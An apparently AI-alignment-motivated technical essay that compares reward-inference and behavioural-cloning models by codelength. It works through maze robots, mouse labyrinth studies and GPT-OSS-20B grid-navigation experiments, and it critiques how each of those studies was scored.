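A table treats every square separately, so it overstates how many bits a clone needs for learning if the clone can apply what it learned in one square to others. In a corridor, a robot that came in through one opening and doesn't turn back has to leave through the other. A clone that uses the surrounding walls and the last move can learn this once for the whole maze, and then only the junctions take many bits.

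Suppose the record consists of complete walks, and a quarter of the squares in the 100 × 100 maze are junctions with three openings. At each junction two openings remain, so the first visit takes 1 bit. If the clone also assumes that the robot makes the same choice each time, learning the maze takes about 2,500 bits instead of 20,000, plus up to 2 bits for the first move of each walk. This is much less than the figure in the table, but it still grows with the number of squares, because the clone cannot predict which way the robot will turn at a junction it hasn't reached before.

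Experiments by Morin and colleagues suggest that neural networks have the same difficulty. They trained clones to imitate a flawless maze solver in mazes of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 squares, and varied the share of squares included in the training data. A linear model that received the solver's position never reached perfect accuracy. A deeper network did, but only when its training data included enough of the squares. Morin and colleagues argue that in a complex maze there is no obvious simple rule for choosing the best move from a position, so a clone has to memorise the routes.

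The clones were compared with an inverse dynamics model, which has the much easier task of predicting the move from both the current position and the next one. If the robot never bumps into a wall, a linear model with a 4 × 4 matrix of weights is enough for a maze of any size. Used as a baseline, this model would eliminate the gain everywhere, but the receiver doesn't know the next position when it has to decode the move. If a dataset stores each position next to its successor, it is easy to include the next position in the clone's inputs by mistake.

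How much the clone has to learn also depends on its features. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, a clone that uses a weighted sum of *d* features needs an amount of data that grows with *d*, not with the number of states. For a maze robot, a single feature could be enough if it gives the change in distance to the exit after each move. The clone would then have to learn only one weight, and its code would be about as short as the reward-conditioned one. But computing that feature requires knowing where the exit is and solving the maze.

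### How many demonstrations a clone needs

Theorists usually measure a clone by the reward it loses when it acts in the agent's place, and their results also show how the need for data grows with the environment. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied environments with a finite set of states *S* and runs of *H* steps. If the demonstrator's choices involve no chance, a clone that has seen *M* recorded runs loses at most about

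$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{M}$$

in reward, up to a constant factor. No method can do better in the worst case, even if it may ask the demonstrator what to do while it practises. The loss comes only from states that are missing from the record. One factor of *H* reflects the growing chance of reaching such a state during a run, and the other reflects the reward lost afterwards, because a clone that has strayed may never find its way back.

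The number of actions does not appear in the formula because the worst-case analysis counts any guess the clone makes in an unseen state as a failure, whether there are 4 actions or 400. Codelength does depend on the number of actions, because a guess takes 2 bits with 4 actions and 8.6 bits with 400.

The factor of *H*² doesn't apply to codelength either. When a clone encodes a record, it predicts each action from the state the agent actually reached, so one wrong prediction doesn't lead to others. Suppose the clone gives the agent's action a probability of 0.99 at every step of a 100-step run. It encodes the run in only 1.4 bits, but acting on its own, it would complete the run without an error only 37% of the time. Two models with almost the same codelength can therefore perform very differently when they control a robot.

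Rajaraman and colleagues also study how much the learner gains from knowing the rules of the environment. Their method for this case reduces the loss by at least a factor of √*H*, or about 4.5 for a run of 20 moves. But they prove that, for some environments, no method can lose less than about |*S*|*H*/*M*, so knowing the rules doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states. The reward in these proofs can be any function of the state and action, whereas the maze example allows only rewards that specify an exit. The reward-conditioned code stays short in large mazes because the reward has a short description, and knowing the map alone would not keep it short.

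Knowing the environment's rules doesn't shorten the clone's code for the agent's actions either. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, every policy that copies the recorded actions gives the record the same probability, because the record contains nothing about unvisited states. A learner that knows the rules but assumes nothing about the agent's goals still has to guess what the agent would do in those states.

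Seeing every state at least once takes more data than the number of states suggests. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* derives a bound on the chance that *M* demonstrations miss some state that the demonstrator visits:

$$P(\text{some state missing}) \le |S_E|\,(1-p)^M$$

This 2025 paper uses *S<sub>E</sub>* for the set of states the demonstrator visits, and *p* for the probability that a run visits the rarest of them. Suppose the experimenter puts the robot in a random square each time and records one move. By this bound, 760 moves are enough to see every square of the 10 × 10 maze with 95% probability. The 100 × 100 maze needs about 122,000 moves, 160 times as many for 100 times as many squares.

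Foster and colleagues prove that the number of runs a clone needs doesn't depend on how long the runs are, provided that the same parameters apply at every step and the total reward per run stays within a fixed range. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the reward that the clones lost depended on the number of runs but not on their length, although the clones did slightly better with longer runs in Beam Rider.

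The gain is larger when the agent's choice depends on the time as well as its position. For example, a robot must reach the exit before its battery runs out, and heads for a nearer charging point if it can't reach the exit in time. The clone then needs a separate table for every time step. For 100 squares and 50 time steps, this takes 10,000 bits at 2 bits per entry, compared with 200 for a single table. The reward-conditioned code only needs to specify the deadline, which takes 5.6 bits, because the planner works out how the deadline affects the agent's choices.

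*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar result for rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, the model can represent the agent, and the environment is deterministic, the expected extra codelength after *n* runs is about *d*/(2*n*) nats per run. Cloning with *d* features has the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, so the method that can describe the agent with fewer features needs less data. A reward that scores exits and hazards has two weights in a maze of any size, while a policy table has 300 free parameters in the 10 × 10 maze and 30,000 in the 100 × 100 one. In the open room, a clone with a few well-chosen features might need fewer parameters than the reward.

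Chance events make it harder to find the best reward, the one that gives the shortest code for the agent's actions. The usual method matches the average features of the recorded runs, which finds this reward in a deterministic environment. In a windy gridworld, it can give a different reward when the record is finite, because a lucky gust changes the features of a run but not the agent's choices. Minimising codelength directly would avoid this, but the search is then no longer convex and may stop at the wrong reward, making the measured gain too low.

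### New layouts

If the record covers several mazes, the table needs new entries for each one. Suppose the robot solves 50 different 10 × 10 mazes and the record contains one move from each square. The table and the uniform code each take 10,000 bits. Naming the exit's square in every maze reduces the total to about 345 bits. If the exit is marked on each map, the sender can instead say once that the robot goes to the marked square. This takes 3 bits if there are eight kinds of mark, and reduces the total to about 15 bits. The AI alignment researchers mentioned at the start had this advantage of a simple reward over a lookup table in mind.

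Varying the goal has a similar effect. When Morin and colleagues moved the goal between runs in a 10 × 10 maze, a clone that wasn't given the goal's position could not predict every move, even after seeing every possible transition, whereas one that was given it could with enough data. A table would need a row for every pair of square and goal, which takes 20,000 bits for 100 goals.

New layouts can also separate goals that predict the same moves in the old maze, just as moving the cheese separates the two mice. Suppose the exit has always been in the top right corner, so the robot's goal could be either the exit or the corner. The experimenter then moves the exit, and the robot follows it for 20 moves, ten of which lead away from the corner. If the best move has a probability of 0.9, as before, encoding the run takes 3 bits if the goal is the exit and 51 if it is the corner. The new layout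 has to be different enough, because if the exit moves by only one square, the two goals may disagree about only one move, which gives less than 5 bits of evidence.

Textbooks often cite this kind of transfer as an advantage of inferring a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls reward inference a more generalisable alternative to cloning. But Cao and colleagues proved that many rewards lead to the same policy in one maze. These rewards differ by adjustments that depend on where each move leads, so they can predict different behaviour after a wall has moved.

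According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an inferred reward transfers only to environments whose rules leave the same features of the reward undetermined as the original rules do. Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of rules can resolve this ambiguity. Because demonstrations are expensive, the paper proposes algorithms that choose the environments in which to observe the demonstrator.

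A reward that only copies the agent's policy also fails this test, because once the walls have moved, it predicts that the robot will bump into some of them. The sender must then describe a new reward for each layout, which takes about 200 bits per 10 × 10 maze, as many as the table needs.

The test also depends on what the agent knows and whether it can plan. The reward-conditioned code assumes that the robot knows the new map, but a robot that has never been there may have to explore first. Its detours would be encoded as slips, and the gain would drop although the goal hasn't changed. The experimenter can let the robot explore before recording, or the planner can model what the robot knows at each step, which takes much longer to compute. The gain also drops if the robot has memorised its old route and cannot plan, and further exploration doesn't restore it.

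## Reward models and behavioural models compared on the same data

We chose the maze robot's goal and habits ourselves, so its codelengths could not show how much a goal shortens the encoding of real behaviour. Mice are a harder test. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports the movements of 19 mice in a maze with 127 junctions and dead ends, and several groups have fitted reward functions to those movements. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. The other nine had drunk enough beforehand and had no water port in the maze.

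### How much a goal could save

A typical mouse made about 15,000 moves in one night. It needed about 450 turns to make the 83 dead-end visits mentioned earlier, so roughly one move in six started from a dead end, where the mouse could only turn back. The other 12,500 or so moves were choices among three passages, and the uniform code uses about 20,000 bits to encode them.

The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time exploring and the rest on direct runs to the water or the exit. If their moves divide in the same proportion, the runs contain about 2,400 choices and take 3,800 bits to encode, so naming the water port and the exit as goals can save at most that many. The best of the goal-free models described earlier, a Markov chain that predicts each move from the last few places, needed 1.216 bits per choice during exploration. This saves about 3,700 bits compared with random choice.

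The message also has to specify when each run begins and where it leads. If a mouse makes 300 runs of eight moves each, this takes about 2,300 bits, so the two goals save only 1,500 bits. The real saving may be larger, because some runs are predictable. For example, the thirsty mice began about half of their visits to the maze with a trip to the water.

One journey home, however impressive, is not enough to make "it wants to go home" the shorter description of a mouse's behaviour. On its first journey home, nearly every mouse started from a dead end and chose correctly at six junctions in a row, often along a different route from the one it had taken on the way in. Six random choices among three passages take 9.5 bits to encode, but mice rarely turn back at a junction, and a code that rules out turning back needs only 6 bits for the same journey. If the mouse had made 100 moves by then, announcing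 the switch to a new goal would take 6.7 bits, more than the 6 bits that knowing the goal could save.

Comparing the water port with symmetric places gives better evidence of a goal. The researchers counted long direct paths to the port and to three other nodes in equivalent positions. A turning habit that is the same everywhere leads to all four equally often. For one mouse, long paths to the water were no more common than paths to each of the other nodes until 2,070 seconds into the experiment, when they suddenly became five times as common. Recording which of the four places a long path leads to takes 2 bits before the change and about 1.55 afterwards. The difference of 0.45 bits per path is small, but no such turning habit can account for it. A table with separate probabilities for each junction could account for it, because it can learn the route to the port.

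### Rewards that change during a trip

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) gives every place in the maze a reward and lets the rewards change during a trip. The reward is a weighted sum of a few maps with 127 numbers each, and the weights drift from second to second. At each step the mouse can stay, go left, go right or reverse. The model assumes the mouse is soft-optimal and plans at every moment as if the current rewards would last forever.

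The model was fitted separately to 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 trips by the other mice, with a fifth of each set held out for scoring. Each trip is about 20 moves long. Two reward maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map rewards the water port and the other rewards home, and home becomes the more attractive after about six seconds. For the other mice, a map that rewards many places away from home replaces the water map.

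The score is in bits per decision on held-out trips, but the paper gives the values only in graphs. The model with a changing reward clearly beat two models with a fixed reward and random choice, the only goal-free model in the comparison.

The fixed-reward models had no time input, and this alone could explain much of their poor performance. A thirsty mouse passes the same junctions on the way to the water and on the way back. A model whose only input is the mouse's place has to give the same probabilities both times, so it predicts at least one direction badly. The changing-reward model gets the elapsed seconds as side information, which the other models lack. The natural goal-free comparison is a cloned table with one row per place for the outward journey and another for the return, 254 rows in all, but the paper doesn't test it.

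The choice of trips would also help such a table. Each of the ten thirsty mice completed over a hundred trips, and the researchers used a clustering algorithm to select similar ones, partly to reduce variation. The 200 trips are therefore less than a fifth of the total and unusually alike, so I expect a simple pattern model to do well on them.

Held-out scoring also leaves out the bits needed to describe the reward function. Two maps and their weights over 20 steps come to 294 numbers. At the usual rate of half the logarithm of the sample size per number, describing them takes about 1,700 bits, or about 0.4 bits per decision. The uniform code takes 8,000 bits for all 4,000 decisions. The true length of the reward function is lower than 1,700 bits because the weights change smoothly, so they take fewer bits to describe than independent numbers.

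In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, Crompe and colleagues (2023) refitted the same 407 trips with models in which the mouse switches between a few fixed rewards. They trained each model ten times from different starting points and kept the run that scored highest on the test trips. Choosing a run this way makes its test score too high, so the models must be scored on new trips before they can be compared with a clone.

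### Three goals for a whole night

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 238 long sequences of 500 steps each from the ten thirsty mice, instead of selected trips. The model has three hidden modes, each with its own reward, and the chance of changing mode depends on where the mouse is. The fitted rewards correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring.

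The rewards can depend on the current place and the previous one, because the port gives no second drink for 90 seconds. In the exploring mode, the fitted reward is 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying there. On held-out data, this version predicted better than versions with a simpler reward or switching rule, and versions with a longer memory predicted better still. The labyrinth test compared only reward models.

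The model's equations imply that the extra memory changes what the reward can express. Within one mode, the value of a move is the reward for the current situation plus the discounted value of the next situation. The current reward is the same whichever move the mouse makes, so it cancels when the model converts values into probabilities. The next situation includes the new place and the current one but not the place before that, so within a mode the probability of each move depends only on where the mouse is now.

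Those probabilities can also take any values, because the copying construction of Cao and colleagues works when every passage has its own reward. Three rewards with this memory can therefore make exactly the same predictions as three cloned tables with the same switching rule. If staying put counts as a move, each reward has 379 numbers and each table has 252. The difference of 127 is one free number for each place, as the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies.

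This would also explain why longer memories helped. If the reward depends on the last three places, a move can depend on the previous place, and the goal-free Markov chains had already shown that the previous place matters. A higher score for a longer memory then reflects a more flexible clone and is weak evidence of what the mice want.

The simplest version, with one reward per place, does rule out some behaviour, because its 127 rewards have to account for 252 free probabilities in each mode. This version scored lower on the labyrinth data, so restricting the model to something like a goal made its predictions worse.

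### A network that chooses the goal

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced the switching rule with a small recurrent network that carries forward a memory of earlier steps. At each step the network assigns weights to three goals, again water, home and exploration. On the same 238 sequences, the model's average test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues. If these figures are in nats per step, which seems likely from their size, encoding the actions takes 0.94 bits per step with the recurrent model and 1.05 with Ke and colleagues' model.

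The goal-free Markov chains were scored differently, only on exploration and only at junctions. The first three rows below are a rough conversion of their scores, assuming that one step in six starts from a dead end and takes no bits to encode, and that the chains predict the direct runs as well as they predict exploration.

| Code for a thirsty mouse's moves | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Random choice among open passages | about 1.3 |
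| Four turning biases, such as preferring to go forward | about 1.2 |
| Markov chain on the last few places | about 1.0 |
| Three switching rewards (Ke and colleagues) | 1.05 |
| Three rewards chosen by a network (Sheng and colleagues) | 0.94 |

The estimates are too rough to rank the last three rows, but they show that a plain goal-free model comes close to the reward models. It could probably improve, since the researchers trained each chain on a single mouse, while the reward models pooled all ten. The direct runs should also be easier to predict than exploration. The last two rows exclude the information needed to specify the rewards, and the third excludes the information needed to specify the chain.

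The lowest figure, 0.94, also needs checking, because the network's input at each step of the labyrinth experiment includes the mouse's move at that step. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin at every fork, and the model has one reward that predicts "left" with probability 0.9 and another that predicts "right" with probability 0.9. A network with the move in its input can always choose the reward that fits. Each move then appears to take 0.15 bits, although a coin toss takes 1. A receiver couldn't decode such a message without already knowing the move. If the test score uses weights calculated this way, 0.94 is too low. A penalty on rapid changes of goal limits the effect in the labyrinth runs, and calculating the weights from earlier steps only would remove it.

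Even if the score is sound, it does not come from the rewards. Sheng and colleagues give every move in every place its own reward and model the mice as Boltzmann-rational. Such rewards can reproduce any table of move probabilities. We can set each move's value to the logarithm of its probability, then subtract the discounted value of the best next move to get the reward. The best-fitting rewards therefore predict the same moves as three tables cloned from the behaviour. The improvement over Ke and colleagues comes from how the network chooses among the tables. The network has around 50,000 weights, so it is itself a flexible goal-free model.

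A reward could be short enough to count as a goal if it named only the water port and the exit. Naming the port takes 7 bits, since there are 127 places, and naming the exit takes at most another 7. A code could plan for each of these goals, use the four turning biases for exploration, and learn when the mouse switches between goals and exploration. Comparing this code with a Markov chain on the same steps would measure how many bits the two goals save. None of these studies reports a score for such a code.

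### A reward model against its own clone

Ke and colleagues also ran a direct comparison with behavioural cloning, using different mice. A depth camera recorded these mice as they wandered around an empty arena without any explicit reward. Earlier software had divided their behaviour into short "syllables", such as grooming or sniffing. The data consist of 159 sequences of 300 syllables, limited to the nine most common ones. The current syllable is the state and the next syllable is the action. Because repeats are merged, each syllable has eight possible successors, so the uniform code takes 3 bits per step.

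The two goal-free models also switch between hidden modes, but in each mode they learn the probability of the next syllable directly. Ke and colleagues describe this as behavioural cloning without a reward. In one model the chance of switching modes depends on the current syllable, and in the other it doesn't. The reward models have the same two options. All four reward models scored higher than both goal-free models on the held-out fifth of the sequences, over ten runs. Ke and colleagues show the scores in a graph and conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour.

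This comparison is the fairest of the mouse studies because it satisfies the equal-side-information rule. But its result is puzzling. Each mode's reward applies to transitions from one syllable to another, so the simplest reward model can reproduce any table of transition probabilities and can represent exactly the same behaviour as the simpler clone. If both had reached their best fit to the training data, they would have predicted the held-out data equally well.

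A shortage of data can't explain the gap either. The clone has 315 parameters (five modes with 63 free probabilities each), and the models trained on about 38,000 steps. By the usual approximation, a well-fitted clone loses only about 0.006 bits per step on new data compared with the best possible clone. A visible lead for the reward models must therefore come mostly from how the models were fitted, for example from different starting points or from searches that stopped at different local optima. Better training of the clone would probably remove it.

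The experiment also recorded dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on codelength. Two of the five fitted reward maps correlated with dopamine fluctuations, at 0.40 and 0.48, which suggests that the maps reflect something in the animals' brains. However, a clone's log-probabilities are themselves a valid reward for the same behaviour, so the same correlation should be calculated for them before it is treated as evidence for the reward model over the clone.

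### Language-model agents

Arghal and colleagues (February 2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with those of an optimal planner for the goal square, which is the goal-based half of a compression test. They generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total. They reported accuracy (the share of moves that were optimal) rather than log-likelihood.

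In one part of the evaluation, accuracy was 100% on grids without inner walls and fell to 94.5%, 88.9%, 87.3%, 84.4% and 66.6% as the walls became denser. It also fell with grid size, from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Chance levels differ across these figures, because random choice scores up to 50% on an open grid, where two of the four moves are usually optimal, and 25% in a maze without loops, where only one is.

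The study doesn't compare the reward function with a goal-free model. On open grids, the rule "step towards the goal's row or column" also scores 100%, and a clone that receives the relative position of the goal could learn it from a few runs. The mazes are a harder test, and I expect the reward to save many bits there, because naming the marked square once covers every layout, as it did for the robot's 50 mazes. At 66.6% accuracy, though, the saving depends on how predictable the mistakes are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Accuracy also doesn't measure how the model chooses between equally good moves on more open grids.

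Codelength is harder to define for language models than for mice, because language models often write out their reasoning before they act. Arghal and colleagues found that, after the reasoning, the probability the model gives to its chosen move approaches 1. A receiver who has the reasoning text needs almost no bits for the move, whether it is good or bad. Without the text, the receiver has to average over many possible lines of reasoning. Arghal and colleagues estimated the averaged probabilities by counting moves over the runs on each grid. If the model visited a square only once, this method gives the recorded move a probability of 1, the same error as scoring a clone on its own training data. A codelength calculated from these counts would be too short.

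The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, so anyone who has its weights already has a perfect clone of it. They can run the model on the same grids and encode its moves with its own probabilities, and no reward function can give a shorter code. A reward function can only improve on a weaker baseline, such as a small network trained on the recorded moves, so much of the result would depend on that network's size and training.

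The researchers also tested planning on the agent's own map of the grid instead of the true one. They trained a classifier to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations, then planned on the resulting map. If the agent has a wrong picture of the grid, planning on that picture should predict its moves better. On average over the grid sizes, however, planning on the decoded map predicted 82.5% of the moves, compared with 86.9% for the true map. The decoded map gave correct predictions for 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map, but wrong predictions for a larger number of moves that were right on the true map.

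Accuracy rose above that of the true map when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty. But a move then counts as right if it is optimal for any candidate, so adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it. Comparing codelengths would correct for this, because a code that allows ten positions has to divide its probability among all the moves that are optimal for any of them. Only that comparison could show whether the decoded beliefs help to predict the agent.

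The researchers also tried grids that hide most squares until the agent comes near, but left them out of the main study. On these grids, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, which they describe as a frontier model, did the same, and its reasoning dealt mostly with the current square. Encoding such moves with a planner that has perfect memory would produce a long list of mistakes, and a context model that uses only the nearby squares might well produce shorter code. Newer models may not behave this way.

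The evaluation by Everitt and colleagues compares total reward with that of random choice. It does not include a codelength either, and newer models have superseded the eight it covers. Unlike the mouse studies, it checks whether a model's scores are similar across tasks, and it found them fairly consistent. The compression gain would need rescaling before anyone could check its consistency across tasks.
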